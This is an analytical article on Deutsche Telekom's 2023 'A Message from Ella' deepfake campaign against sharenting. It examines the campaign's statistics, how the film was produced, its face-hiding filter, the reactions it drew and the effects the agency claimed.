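# Deutsche Telekom's "A Message from Ella": the 2023 deepfake campaign about posting children's photos

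## Sharenting and the figures behind the campaign, 2015 to 2022

"A Message from Ella" is a short film that the German telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom released in July 2023 to warn parents about posting photos of their children online. It opened the company's #ShareWithCare campaign. Its central figure is a deepfake, meaning an image, video or sound recording of a person made or altered with machine learning to look or sound real. The film is about sharenting, a blend of "sharing" and "parenting" that refers to parents posting photos, videos or details of their children online.

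Sharenting is common. In autumn 2025, Ipsos B&A surveyed 1,028 parents in Ireland and 1,019 in France for the two countries' privacy regulators (Irish Data Protection Commission, 2026). Three-quarters had shared something about their children online in the past year, and one in three did so daily or several times a week, The Irish Times reported in *‘Sharenting’ is riskier than ever but that probably won’t stop us* (2026). Most wanted to share moments with friends and family, and about nine in ten restricted who could see the posts.

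Deutsche Telekom, based in Bonn, is Germany's largest network operator. It had already spent years on an initiative against online hate speech, "Gemeinsam gegen Hass im Netz" ("together against hate online"). Its advertising agency presented the work on sharenting as a continuation of that commitment in *#ShareWithCare*, a case summary that GWA, the German association of communications agencies, published in 2025.

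Deutsche Telekom used two figures to argue that parents should worry. In its release for the film, *Deepfake spot raises awareness of the issue of "sharenting"*, the company wrote that the average child has 1,500 pictures online by the age of five, and that experts expect two-thirds of all identity theft cases to involve sharenting by 2030. Both figures came from publicity for online safety campaigns in Britain, and both were wrong or at least unreliable by the time the film appeared. Nominet, the organisation behind the first, had since published a much lower figure, and the second was being quoted without a qualification that changed its meaning.

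### 1,500 photos by the age of five

For an online safety campaign in early 2015, Nominet, the .uk domain registry, commissioned the digital parenting company Parent Zone to poll 2,000 parents about the pictures they posted. Nominet reported in *Today’s children will feature in almost 1,000 online photos* that a child would appear in 973 by their fifth birthday. Parent Zone repeated the poll with 2,000 parents in August 2016, and in *Parents ‘oversharing’ family photos online, but lack basic privacy know-how* Nominet put the new total at 1,498, a rise of 54%. Telekom's figure of 1,500 is this total rounded up.

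The 2016 study was called "Share with Care", seven years before Telekom used the phrase as a hashtag. Telekom's releases credit the photo figure only to "studies" and do not mention Nominet, so Telekom may have borrowed the name or chosen it by coincidence.

Nominet's totals for photos posted by age five seem to be one year's average multiplied by five, rather than counts of any actual child's pictures. The 2016 total of 1,498 divided by five is 299.6, and the yearly average for 2016 was just under 300. The 2015 numbers fit the same pattern, since 195 photos a year for five years comes to 975. This method assumes that parents post at a steady rate from birth, an assumption that may be fairly harmless (in 2015 the yearly average was 195 for the youngest children and 208 for all those under 16). The yearly average itself is less reliable, because it depends on parents' own estimates of how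 much they post and a minority of very keen posters can pull it upward.

For Safer Internet Day in February 2018, Nominet published *More than 2.7m parents share family photos with complete strangers online*, which gave a much lower average of 71 photos and 29 videos a year.

| Survey | Pollster and sample | Photos a year | Photos by fifth birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Parent Zone, 2,000 parents | 195 | 973 |
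| 2016 | Parent Zone, 2,000 parents of children aged 0–13 | 299 | 1,498 |
| 2018 | Opinium, 2,001 parents of children aged 0–13, asked about the youngest child | 71, plus 29 videos | 355 (71 × 5) |

At 71 photos a year, a child would have 355 photos online by age five, less than a quarter of the number in Telekom's release. With videos, the total would be 500. Nominet's newer figures had therefore superseded its own headline figure more than five years before the film came out.

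The two surveys are not strictly comparable. Nominet had changed pollsters, and the new one, Opinium, asked parents only about their youngest child, whereas Nominet described the 2016 average as photos of "their children". A mother of three who answered in 2016 may have counted pictures of all three. But this cannot explain much of the drop by itself, because the 2016 average is 4.2 times the later one and few families have four children. Nominet suggested that parents had either become more aware of oversharing or moved their pictures to private group chats on apps such as WhatsApp. If they moved them to group chats, many of the photos are still online but harder for strangers to find.

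Results from polls of this kind can also vary widely. In January 2025 the research firm Perspectus Global surveyed 2,019 British parents for Proton, a Swiss privacy technology company, as Fox News reported in *Peek-a-boo, big tech sees you*. The parents uploaded an average of 63 photos a month to social media, according to HerFamily's *Experts warn parents to be mindful of what photos they share online*. That is 756 a year, more than ten times Nominet's 2018 average, though parents also post pictures without children in them. A cautious writer in 2023 could have said that British parents post somewhere between dozens and hundreds of photos a year, but would have had no good basis for a single worldwide number.

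Some organisations switched to the newer figure. The Children's Commissioner for England, who speaks for children's interests, used the 71 photos and 29 videos in a report on children's data and announced a total of 1,300 photos and videos by the age of 13, which is 100 a year for 13 years. American journalists kept using the old figure. In *The Problem with Too Much Screen Time and Too Little Privacy*, an opinion piece for The New York Times, Kamenetz (2019) wrote of "nearly 1,500 images" and credited "one study from Britain". Two months later, the host of an NPR radio segment with Kamenetz, *What Parents May Not Realize When They Post About Their Kids Online* (2019), repeated the number and attributed it to "one British study". Neither mentioned Nominet by name, which made the correction harder to find.

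Telekom added that parents upload the 1,500 pictures without the child's consent. Nominet's photo count includes no such finding, but Nominet asked parents about permission separately in its surveys. In 2018, 51% of parents never asked their children or saw no need to, while 18% always checked that the child was happy before uploading. In 2015, almost a third said their child had stopped them from posting a photo. The claim therefore describes a common habit reasonably well, and it is necessarily true of babies, who cannot consent, but it is too sweeping to apply to every picture of the average child.

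### Two-thirds of identity theft by 2030

The second number came from Barclays, a British bank, which predicted in May 2018 that by 2030 sharenting "could" account for two-thirds of online identity theft "committed against young people". Barclays made the prediction while promoting its #DigiSafe campaign, which urged parents to tidy up their social media profiles before a public holiday. Edinburgh Chamber of Commerce reprinted the Scottish version of the announcement, including the prediction, as *Scottish parents beware over-sharing on social media*. The British fraud-prevention body Cifas defines identity theft, or identity fraud, as stealing someone's personal details and using them, in *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*. The usual aim is to get money, credit or goods.

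Barclays was concerned about identity fraud. A fraudster often needs only a name, a date of birth and an address to impersonate someone. Parents reveal these online over the years, along with details that can help a criminal guess a password, such as the names of schools and pets or the mother's maiden name. The information stays online, and once the child grows up and starts earning, a criminal can use it to get into bank accounts, take out loans or buy things.

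Nearly everything on that list is a written fact about the child. The bank's argument concerns photographs mainly because they may contain such facts, and it does not involve cloned faces or voices. The forecast therefore gives little support to the film's specific warning that a single photo is enough to produce a talking double.

Barclays also predicted as many as 7.4 million incidents a year by 2030, and an annual cost to today's under-18s of £676 million. That sum appears in the Scottish text, in the UK-wide version printed by the trade magazine VanillaPlus, and in a report by Tech Monitor. BBC News, in *'Sharenting' puts young at risk of online fraud*, gave £667 million, apparently swapping two digits. Dividing the cost by the number of incidents gives about £91 each, which is surprisingly little for a crime that supposedly includes bank loans and credit cards. Barclays may have expected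 mostly small purchases, or it may have calculated the two numbers separately.

The forecast can't be checked, because the bank's announcement doesn't explain its method. It gives exact survey percentages (for example, 75% of parents share images that may contain useful personal information) but no sample size. Barclays also didn't give a starting count of identity fraud against young people, or explain how it used parents' posts in 2018 to predict crimes twelve years later. Such a forecast needs an estimate of how often criminals take a victim's details from a parent's old posts rather than, say, a hacked company database. The source of the details is hard to establish even for a fraud that has already happened. The two-thirds figure is best read as a bank's guess in support of a publicity campaign.

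As others repeated the guess, they stated it with more certainty and sometimes applied it more broadly. The BBC changed "could" to "will" but kept the restriction to young people. *Snap Decisions*, a University of Florida profile of the law professor Stacey Steinberg, credited Barclays with a prediction about identity theft cases in general. Telekom's July 2023 release referred to "all identity theft cases". A press text that Ads of Brands published as *Telekom Launches AI Campaign with Deepfake of a Girl* said the cases "will occur in this way", directly after a passage about uploaded pictures. Deutsche Telekom repeated the broad version in *#ShareWithCare*, its announcement of the campaign's German launch that September. PetaPixel's *Terrifying Ad Warns Parents Against Sharing Photos of Their Kids Online* (2023) still used the narrower wording, fraud "affecting a young generation", which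 it took from the trade magazine Adweek.

Dropping those few words makes the claim far larger. If, for illustration, young people make up a quarter of all identity fraud victims in 2030, and Barclays is right that sharenting will lie behind two-thirds of their cases, it would account for about 17% of all cases, plus a small number involving older victims. The actual share may differ, but dropping the words certainly exaggerates sharenting's role, because most people who will be middle-aged or old in 2030 grew up before social media existed, when their parents had nowhere to post their baby pictures.

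Both of Telekom's releases name The New Yorker, not Barclays, as the source of the forecast. *Instagram, Facebook, and the Perils of "Sharenting"* (2019), a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, records that the magazine ran an article on sharenting by Hua Hsu in September 2019, about the legal scholar Leah Plunkett's book *Sharenthood*. Whether Hsu mentioned the forecast is unconfirmed, but the article came out more than a year after the bank's announcement, so it could not have been the original source.

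In its 2024 entry for the Cannes Lions advertising awards, the campaign's agency, adam&eve Berlin (2024), instead credited the forecast of two-thirds of identity fraud cases by 2030 to The New York Times. A second entry by adam&eve Berlin (2024), in another category, has the same sentence. Kamenetz's opinion piece in that newspaper does not contain the forecast. A more likely connection is a New York Times video in which teenagers confront their mothers about old posts. Lifehacker Australia quoted the newspaper's description of the video, which lists the dangers of "data broker profiling, hacking, facial recognition tracking, pedophilia and other threats". Telekom's release has almost the same list in the same order, so whoever drafted it had probably read the newspaper's text or an article quoting it. The Lifehacker article also contains the two-thirds forecast, but credits it to Barclays.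 It remains unconfirmed that The New York Times ever printed the number.

In the 2025 German case summary, the agency cited no source for the claim about all identity theft or for its statement that 75% of parents share pictures of their children on social media. Barclays had published the same percentage for British parents in 2018.

The forecast is still in use, including by organisations parents have good reason to trust. *How identity theft impacts children*, from the online safety group Internet Matters, names Barclays and applies the forecast only to young people, as the Children's Commissioner did. The World Economic Forum's *What parents should know before posting about kids online* omits that limit and attributes the forecast to "a UK study". Ireland's Data Protection Commission also omits it on its page *“Pause Before You Post” Awareness Campaign*, and gives the cause as "parents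 sharing images", although Barclays had written about personal information. The regulator's footnote cites a "report" of May 2018 but gives the headline of the BBC's news story as its title. Telekom's current advice to parents, *Take care when sharing children’s photos*, contains neither the forecast nor the figure of 1,500 photos.

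## What the film shows and how it was made, late 2022 to July 2023

Seven seconds into the film, a caption states that 75% of parents share their children's data on social media. It accompanies four clips of the kind parents post. A girl swims in an indoor pool, boys play on a slide and in a park, and another girl dares to touch an insect. The film-makers blurred all the children's faces. *Message from Ella Without Consent to Children's Privacy via Sharenting*, a conference paper by Ansori, Lestari and other education researchers in Indonesia, records these scenes and their timings.

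The story then turns to nine-year-old Ella, whose parents regularly post photos and videos of her. At 33 seconds, one of the photos appears as an Instagram post. Software then cuts out her face and ages it on a screen of program code. Her parents are at the cinema, and according to PetaPixel, a grown-up Ella appears on the big screen in front of them. She starts to speak at 54 seconds. Ansori and colleagues call her a teenager, but Deutsche Telekom describes her as an adult woman.

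Ella's speech is short. Gerety Awards' *Without Consent*, the film's page on an advertising prize's site, has one video of 2 minutes 5 seconds and another of 2 minutes 48 seconds. If the timings above belong to the shorter one, she speaks for little more than a minute. She begins cheerfully by remarking on how neat the technology is, as Muse by Clios' *Deutsche Telekom Deepfakes a Kid to Warn Parents About Deepfakes* paraphrases it. Then her tone changes. Good Morning America's *Sharing photos of your kids?* (2023) quotes her telling her parents that for them "these pictures are just memories, but for others they are data", and that for her they may be "the beginning of a horrible future".

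Ella describes four things that could happen to her:

- **Identity fraud.** Someone could steal her identity, and she could go to prison as a result. The fake adult Ella has a passport and a credit history, according to Faithit's *Shocking New Ad Shows What AI Could Mean for Parents*. The advertising newsletter Figment lists "wrongful imprisonment" and "credit fraud" among the consequences in the film.
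- **A cloned voice.** Someone could take her voice from a video and use it to fool her parents, as the parenting site Mom.com recounts in *Chilling AI-Generated Ad May Have Parents Rethinking Posting Their Kids’ Pictures*. PetaPixel describes this as a deepfaked scam.
- **Humiliation.** An odd or unflattering photo could become a meme, and other people could bully her with it.
- **Sexual abuse images.** Someone could use her pictures to make child sexual abuse material.

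Accounts of the film differ on the last of these. In their Indonesian paper, Ansori and colleagues give it as child trafficking. Good Morning America and Faithit both report child sexual abuse material, while Muse by Clios and PetaPixel use the older term, child pornography. The agency's award entries also list sexual abuse images among the dangers of sharenting and never mention trafficking. Ansori and colleagues' numbered list of harms also skips from three to five, so they may have edited the paper in a hurry. "Child trafficking" is almost certainly their mistake.

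According to Faithit's writer, the film also points out that most parents have online "friends" they do not know in real life. Adland's *Deutsche Telekom creates a message from the future* says the film ends with a link to Telekom's advice for parents.

In an entry for the Eurobest advertising awards, the agency argued that parents tend to think a child's safety online depends on what the child does, so they concentrate on controlling their children and overlook their own posts (Love the Work, 2023). For this reason, the film has a daughter tell her parents how to behave. Ageing her makes this reversal believable, since few nine-year-olds could explain credit fraud.

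However, none of the four harms requires an aged face. Bullies and abusers would use pictures of the girl as she looks now, and a scammer trying to frighten her parents would clone her present voice. Identity fraud depends mostly on written details, as in the Barclays forecast, and a criminal planning to travel on a passport in Ella's name would want his own face in it. The aged face, the film's most striking effect, is therefore a storytelling device that only loosely demonstrates the crimes Ella describes.

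### From one photo to a talking adult

Uli Klenke, Telekom's chief brand officer, said in a June 2024 company release that Telekom and its partners had the idea at the end of 2022. The film came out roughly half a year later, on 3 July 2023. adam&eveBerlin developed it with DDB Germany, part of the same agency group. Sergej Moya directed, Tempomedia Berlin produced the film, and Supercontinent handled post-production. Denis Leonov led the machine-learning engineering.

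The technique was face replacement, in which a trained model puts one person's face on another person's filmed performance and keeps the performer's expressions. According to the agency's Eurobest entry, this usually takes many videos of the person whose face will appear. To stress how much harm a single picture can do, the agency set out to make the whole deepfake from one JPEG, a photo of nine-year-old Ella. adam&eveDDB's *How did A&E Berlin use AI to launch “Share with Care”?*, on the agency's website, gives the same account.

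First, the team gave the photo to an AI system that aged the girl's features and produced a realistic picture of an adult. Such a system adds signs of age learned from pictures of other people, so it can produce a plausible woman who resembles the girl, but it can't predict how a particular child will look as an adult. Nobody can check the likeness until the actress reaches adulthood in the early 2030s.

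The team then trained a second model to find faces in video and replace them with the aged face. Finally, it filmed a stand-in actress delivering Ella's message and ran the footage through this model. The resulting film shows the actress's expressions and emotions on Ella's face.

The middle step is the hardest to reconcile with a single photo. A portrait shows one expression from one angle, but a woman who is talking blinks, moves her head and opens her mouth. The agency does not say how the model could produce the missing expressions and angles. It may have been trained first on pictures of many other people, or the team may have generated extra portraits of the adult Ella and trained it on those.

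The single-photo claim is fair if it means that the team needed only one picture of Ella, but misleading if it suggests that the picture was enough to make the film. The photo was the starting point for the face, while the stand-in supplied the body, movements and acting, and the agency's writers supplied the words. The credits in Muse by Clios also list a cinematographer, an editor, a colourist, a visual effects supervisor and a sound studio.

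The voice probably did not come from the girl either. YPulse's *A German brand released a scary AI-generated ad to raise awareness*, a short news item from a youth research firm, reported that AI had changed both her appearance and her voice. The agency's description, which is much closer to the source, covers only the face. The simplest explanation is that the audience hears the stand-in or another adult performer. The film also has a German version, so someone must have recorded the message again or used software to translate it. Cloning Ella's voice would require a recording rather than a photo, and the film's warning concerns her voice in posted videos.

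A human actor played the adult daughter under a digital face, which some admirers of the film overlooked. Figment argued that using a human actor in the role would have made the film fiction, and that the deepfake instead made it a live demonstration of the threat. The film shows that a skilled team could put a child's aged face on a convincing performance in 2023, but it is weaker evidence of what a lone criminal could have done that year with the same photo.

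In one of its 2024 award entries, the agency adam&eve Berlin wrote that it had used "the same AI and deepfake technology used by scammers". That may be true of the general method, because face replacement was already widely known. But scammers rarely have a director and a machine-learning engineer, and they don't need cinema quality to fool someone on a phone screen.

The work has since become much easier. In Google's *Recreating a 70-year love story frame by frame*, online by September 2026, the writer restores old photographs of their parents and uses the company's video models to animate them in their twenties. The writer doesn't mention using a stand-in or a specially trained face model.

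Telekom also claimed in its July 2023 release that nobody had previously made a virtually aged deepfake of a nine-year-old who could "act and argue like an adult woman". The company offered no evidence, and the claim is so narrow that it would be hard to disprove. Someone could have made one earlier for a private video or an unreleased test without Telekom knowing.

### Whether Ella and her parents were real

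Ella and her parents are fictional characters. Telekom's first release said the film "stages and exaggerates" a social experiment that the company thought someone could have carried out with existing technology. The release also said the deepfake was based on the image of a nine-year-old actress. Two months later, Deutsche Telekom called Ella "fictitious" and the video an "exaggerated presentation of a real problem". Good Morning America reported that actors also played the mother and father, and Muse by Clios wrote that "everyone here is an actor".

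Other outlets missed that the film used actors. Adland reported that the agency had "found a young German girl" whose parents were oversharing, and had used her to deliver the message. eSlogan Magazine's *Deutsche Telekom’s commercial is a shocking warning about Social Media* called the film a hidden-camera recording of Ella surprising her parents. *‘Without Consent’ social experiment campaign reveals the horror of digital footprint*, on the Philippine site Inquirer POP!, presented it as a social experiment involving a small family. PetaPixel retold the family's story without mentioning the actors, so a reader could easily have taken the film for a documentary.

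Telekom's phrase "social experiment" probably caused some of the confusion. People often use it for videos in which unsuspecting members of the public react to a set-up, and the film closely imitates that form, including the parents' shock in the cinema. Telekom's release described the parents as "surprised" without adding that they were acting. A journalist who skimmed the release could have missed the word "stages".

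The agency's later descriptions of the source photo added to the confusion. The 2023 Eurobest entry described it as "just like those that can easily be found on social media", which implies only that it looked like a typical family snapshot. By 2024, adam&eve Berlin was telling another award jury that it had used a photo posted on social media. *Without Consent*, a page on the website of BBDO, another advertising agency, likewise refers to "a single photo shared on social media". Both versions could be true if the young actress's family or agent had posted the picture. More likely, the later texts present the photo's history in the film's story as its real history.

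Because the parents in the film are played by actors, their horror shows only how the director expected parents to react. Footage of real parents who had just discovered a deepfake of their daughter would be evidence, from at least one family, of how people react to such a warning. Similarly, the photo of a hired actress shows what a team can do once it has a child's image, but not how easily outsiders can get one. Taking a stranger's picture from Instagram would have shown that.

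Using a real child's photo without permission in a film called "Without Consent" would have been very hard to defend. In its release for the film, Telekom says every person, "including a child", has the right to make decisions about their own digital identity. The company hired an actress, and the credits include a casting firm, Juntke Casting, so her parents or guardians presumably agreed to the work.

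Telekom's releases and the agency's award entries do not mention whether the girl herself consented, whether she knew the film would link her face to sexual abuse images, or whether she can have it withdrawn when she is older. A nine-year-old can understand that she is acting in a film, but it is much harder for her to judge what it will mean at 20 to have been the face of a worldwide campaign about such images. Her parents had to make that judgement for her, as parents do when they post a photo, though in this case they had a contract and professional advice available.

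The credits in Muse by Clios and on the Gerety Awards page list the designer of the campaign's face-hiding filter and the account manager, but none of the performers. Telekom puts "Ella" in quotation marks when it refers to the actress, so it may not be the girl's real name. Leaving her name out gives her some privacy, although anyone who knows her can recognise her from the photo in the film.

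## Release, reactions and measured effects, 2023 to 2025

"A Message from Ella" went online at the start of July 2023, but sources differ on the exact day. Gerety Awards gives 3 July, and Inquirer POP! dates the YouTube launch to 2 July. The agency wrote in its Eurobest public relations entry, archived online by Love the Work (2023), that Telekom published the film on its own channels on 1 July. For the first two months the campaign relied on those channels and on unpaid coverage. Telekom posted the film on TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, where parents share pictures of their children.

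On 13 July, PetaPixel reported that the film had drawn more than 5.5 million views on social media in a single day. Most of these probably came from feeds and reposts, because in early September Deutsche Telekom still put the film's YouTube audience at only "over a million people".

The German launch followed on 4 September, with a German version of the film online and, from 7 September, in selected cinemas. Cinema audiences saw Ella as her parents do in the film, on a big screen and without warning. Telekom now also paid for advertising and worked with media partners, and influencers gave parents tips on safer sharing. The campaign website linked to teaching material from Telekom's Teachtoday initiative. The company also recommended an AI issue of its children's magazine *Scroller*, a security guide, and an online course called the "digital driving licence". Much of this material teaches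 general digital skills, with sharenting only a small part.

### The face-hiding filter

The campaign's one practical tool was a filter for social media apps. According to the agency's campaign page on Love the Work, it finds and pixelates any child's face as the parent takes the photo or video. The agency calls the technology facial recognition, though the filter only has to find a face and classify it as a child's, without identifying the child.

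Pixelation protects children less well than it used to, as anlen and Ivens (2026) explain in *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* The two work for the human rights groups WITNESS and Human Rights Watch, which often hide witnesses' faces. Blurring and pixelation average out the detail in a face but leave some information that AI models trained to recover images from noise can use. When anlen and Ivens ran a published photo of two children with blurred faces through commercial "refocusing" tools, the tools produced a plausible face. It may not have been either child's real face, but it suggested age, gender, ethnicity and resemblance.

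The experts they consulted recommended covering the face completely with a solid block of colour. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did something similar the month Telekom released the film. PetaPixel noted that he had posted a family portrait with emojis over the faces of the two older children. An opaque emoji is cruder than a custom-built filter, but it leaves no trace of the face for software to work on.

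For an ordinary family, the filter is still much better than nothing. Somebody looking for pictures to misuse has little reason to reconstruct a pixelated face when there are millions of clear ones. A bigger weakness is that the filter doesn't protect photos that parents have already posted or hide the names, birthdays and schools in their captions, which matter most for identity fraud. The agency's award entries give figures for views, visits and attitudes, but not for how many parents used the filter.

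### Press, police and prizes

The agency counted more than 400 media outlets that covered the film. Its two case summaries for GWA list the magazines *Focus* and *Stern*, the RTL television programme *Punkt 12*, ABC News and The New York Times, although the New York Times article remains unconfirmed. The Eurobest entry adds the Daily Mail, the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet, the Italian and French editions of *Elle*, and CNN Portugal.

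For a report on the film published by Good Morning America on 28 July 2023, ABC News interviewed Rebecca Portnoff, director of data science at Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse online. Portnoff confirmed that offenders alter harmless photos and videos to sexualise children, and said that AI was making this easier. Her comments are valuable support from outside the campaign, but for only one of Ella's four warnings. She also said that the material usually comes from "a child's social media account" or the open web, so parents' posts are only part of the supply. ABC News recommended sharing pictures with family and friends in private albums.

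The agency says the campaign set off a debate in Germany among opinion leaders such as the columnist Sascha Lobo and the YouTubers Alicia Joe and rezo. It quotes none of them, so it is unclear from its summaries whether they praised the film, criticised it or only discussed children's photos at around the same time. In the Eurobest entry, the agency wrote that there was already a public debate about content creators who put their children in videos, and complained that that debate ignored the dangers of ordinary parents' photos.

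The two GWA summaries differ on whether there had been earlier awareness campaigns. In the summary for the Gold award in the "Doing Good" category, the agency wrote that nobody had yet educated the public about this new danger. In the summary for the Bronze award for public relations, GWA reports that the agency mentioned earlier campaigns that had remained isolated. The second account is correct, since Nominet and Barclays had both run such campaigns in Britain.

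The agency also wrote in 2023 that police in Scotland and in the German states of North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse were using the film as an educational tool. In one of its 2024 Cannes Lions entries, adam&eve Berlin widened the German part of this claim to "the state polices across Germany". Deutsche Telekom said in June 2024 that schools, police departments and parents' groups used the film. These claims are plausible, because a free two-minute film suits a school talk or a parents' evening, but they all come from the company and its agency, and none includes a number of schools, sessions or viewers.

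At Cannes in June 2024 the campaign won four Lions:

| Lion | Section | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Digital Craft | AI storytelling |
| Gold | PR | Social behaviour and cultural insight |
| Bronze | PR | Corporate purpose and social responsibility |
| Bronze | Creative Strategy | Brave brands |

It also made six shortlists there. Ophelia Dartey, an art director on the campaign, lists further prizes on the portfolio site Creativepool, including a Eurobest Gold, a Webby, and a Silver and a Bronze from the Art Directors Club. Juries for these prizes judge ideas and craft, and they rely heavily on entrants for information about results. The awards are therefore good evidence that advertising professionals admired the film, but provide little evidence of its effect on parents.

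### Criticism of the sponsor and the tone

Few named writers have published criticism of the film, at least in English. The most pointed came from a writer for the trade magazine Muse by Clios, who asked why a company that provides internet access would publicly suggest that it can see everyone's data and make deepfakes of their children. The writer compared this to cartoon villains showing off their destructive power to prove they deserve to rule, and joked that the horrors Ella describes were all "theoretically worse" than having your phone company deepfake your child to call you out in front of a full room.

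In the film, the photo comes from Instagram, where anyone with access to the account could copy it, and not from a network operator spying on its customers. An operator generally cannot see the pictures in the encrypted traffic it carries. The objection is about the impression the film leaves, since a viewer who remembers only that Telekom turned a little girl into a talking adult may not trust the company more.

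Uli Klenke, Telekom's chief brand officer, had already explained the choice of technology in the launch release: "In the spot, we let the AI warn us about itself." He added that the technology inspires both fascination and awe, and that people have to learn to deal with both. He did not explain why a telephone company should make the film. The agency gave a better answer to that question on BBDO's website, where it called Telekom "a brand that enables this sharing culture" and said the company therefore had a responsibility to warn young parents. The argument is fair, but it is also something of an admission, because Telekom earns money from the connections parents use to upload their pictures.

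Muse by Clios also doubted that fear and shame are the best ways to educate people. The film uses both, frightening parents with prison and sexual abuse and having their own child reproach them. Some researchers have similar worries about the wider public discussion. *Sharenting in Digital Society*, which does not discuss the film, examines whether emotive media reports about sharenting could cause a moral panic, meaning public alarm and a punitive overreaction. In January 2026 The Guardian printed a letter informed by research at Northumbria University. The university lists the letter as *Don’t blame parents for ‘sharenting’* (2026), and the rest of the title is a call to help parents understand the risks.

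Holmes (2024), in *Ranking This Year's PR Lions Winners*, placed the film first among nine leading winners and called it the bravest work in the competition, but expected it to divide juries and leave some viewers "uncomfortable and queasy". Holmes noted that the film carries a warning to viewers. To those made uncomfortable, Holmes could "only point to the results": how many people watched to the end, the film's use by police, and the parents who said they would consider Telekom as a provider.

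Those results do not settle the objection. A film can hold people's attention and still be needlessly frightening, and a parent's interest in a new phone contract does not show whether the film treated parents or its young actress fairly. Holmes's argument works only if the film made children safer, which would justify some discomfort among adults.

### How many people the campaign reached

The agency's figures varied between award entries. The biggest differences are in earned media impressions, which estimate how many times people could have seen unpaid coverage and can count the same person more than once.

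| Measure | Eurobest, 2023 | Cannes Lions, 2024 | GWA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned media impressions | 2.9 billion | 3.7 billion | 41.7 million |
| Views of the film | over 51 million | over 51 million | not given |
| Visits to the German campaign site | over 184,000 | over 184,000 | 211,002 |
| Earlier sharers who planned to protect their children's identity | 55% | 55% | 80% |

The Cannes total for impressions is 89 times the GWA total. The most likely explanation is that the agency counted worldwide coverage for the international juries and only German coverage for the German one, although the GWA summaries also mention ABC News and The New York Times. The methods may also differ. The GWA figure comes from press clippings combined with data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic, while the international entries give no source.

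Impression counts can easily reach the billions. If a news site with 100 million monthly visits runs one article about the film, a generous count adds 100 million impressions, even if only 20,000 people open the article. The Cannes figure equals almost half the world's population and is not a reliable measure of how many people saw the film. Oddly, impressions grew by 800 million between the 2023 and 2024 entries while views and website visits stayed the same. The agency either did not update the views and visits or recalculated the impressions.

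The 51 million views are closer to a real audience, but they are also an imprecise measure, because platforms count views differently and a view may last only a few seconds. The agency reported a "view-through rate" of 64%, against a benchmark of 10%, without saying which platform or which version of the film it had measured. Holmes took this to mean that almost two-thirds of the 51 million views lasted to the end. The agency did not say that, and the rate may apply only to a smaller set of views, such as those on Telekom's own channels.

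The website figure is the most reliable because a company can count visits to its own pages directly. The site had 211,002 visits, more than four times the target of 50,000. The agency called it Telekom's most visited website of the year, but the chart behind that claim covers only the campaign period and compares the site with only four other sections of the company's site (careers, contact, investor relations and job searches), so it supports a much narrower conclusion.

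The agency also reported a 1,000% increase in Google searches for "sharenting", but gave neither a starting level nor dates. Few people search for such a specialised word, so the increase may amount to a small number of searches. It still suggests that the film taught some people the term.

### Parents' habits and intentions

Telekom commissioned its own survey for the German launch. KB&B Family Marketing Experts questioned 795 parents of children up to 14 between 27 July and 1 August 2023, and 86% said they shared photos and videos of their children online. The figure seems to include private messages. Telekom's more detailed results are about messaging services. Among parents of children aged five and under, 70% sent pictures this way at least once a week, compared with 46% of parents of 10- to 14-year-olds. Most parents (85%) said they trusted the recipients not to forward the photos.

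A photo sent to a grandmother on WhatsApp is much less exposed than one on a public Instagram account. She could forward it or lose her phone, but a stranger can't find it by searching. The survey shows that nearly all German parents send pictures of their children to somebody, but not how many do what Ella's parents did.

Telekom headlined the survey with the claim that only a third of parents know about the potential danger of photo misuse. The result was narrower than that, since it showed that a third were aware that one photo is enough for a child to become a victim of identity theft. Many of the other two-thirds may know that people can misuse photos but doubt, with good reason, that a single picture is enough for identity theft.

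In its social media entry for Cannes, on Love the Work (2024), the agency cited another survey of German parents. In that survey, 69% agreed that pictures probably stay online forever, while 38% saw cyberbullying as a likely threat, 29% saw sexual abuse material as one, and 27% identity theft. The agency took this as a sign that parents were unsure how to judge the risks. But a parent can accept that a photo is permanent and still reasonably think that any particular crime is unlikely to happen to their child.

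The agency hired the polling company Appinio to measure the film's effect. In September 2023, Appinio showed the film to 538 parents of children under 14 and questioned them before and after. Two-thirds changed their opinion of sharenting. Among those who had shared pictures, 55% said they would hide their children's identity in future and 38% said they would stop sharing.

The 80% in the GWA summaries probably comes from the same survey, because the agency describes the method and the age group in the same way. It could be higher than the 55% because it counts everyone who chose at least one of the two answers, which would mean that 13% of earlier sharers chose both (55 + 38 − 13 = 80).

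A more serious change in wording presented intentions stated in the survey as actual changes in behaviour. In the text of the GWA summaries, the agency says that four in five parents who had shared carelessly "changed" their behaviour ("änderten ihr Verhalten"), but the label on its own chart nearby says that they "want to" change it ("wollen"). The film's page at D&AD, the British design and advertising awards organisation, describes a behavioural change "proved by a survey", and the BBDO page promises "a real change in behavior". Nobody appears to have checked what the parents later posted.

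A before-and-after survey like this can show that a film immediately changes people's answers. With 538 participants, a change in two-thirds of them is far too large to be sampling error, so the film clearly made an impression. But the parents had just watched a child beg for protection, and they could easily guess which answer the pollster hoped for. Few people would say at that moment that they planned to carry on as before. The survey also can't show whether any intention to change lasted, or how the film affected people who came across it in a feed and could scroll past.

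A better test would have included a control group, as an earlier experiment did. In *Combating sharenting* (2021), Williams-Ceci, Grose and colleagues randomly divided 246 American parents into three groups. One watched a three-minute video about the risks of sharenting, another watched it and then summarised it in writing, and the third watched a video about picky eaters. Before and afterwards, the parents chose which of 16 sample photos and posts they would be willing to publish. Eight of these were of a kind that children in earlier research had objected to.

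Compared with the picky-eater group, parents who only watched the warning did not become significantly less willing to post. Those who also wrote a summary did, but only by about half an item out of the eight objectionable ones. They also became less willing to post harmless pictures, which the researchers had not intended. Neither version made parents think it more important to ask their children for permission.

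The experiment doesn't prove that Telekom's film failed. Its video was informative rather than frightening, the researchers didn't observe real posting, and with about 80 parents in each group, they could have missed a modest effect. But their results make it hard to believe that one viewing of a film permanently changed the habits of four in five parents. They also suggest that schools and police officers who show the film could easily make it more effective by having parents write down afterwards what they learned.

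### What Telekom gained

Telekom had commercial goals as well as social ones. In its campaign brief, it asked for a stronger image of the brand as a "protective force for the digital society", according to the agency's Cannes entry. The GWA summaries give a more specific target, a 10% increase in the share of non-customers who name Telekom as their first choice of provider. The agency reported an increase of 18.8%.

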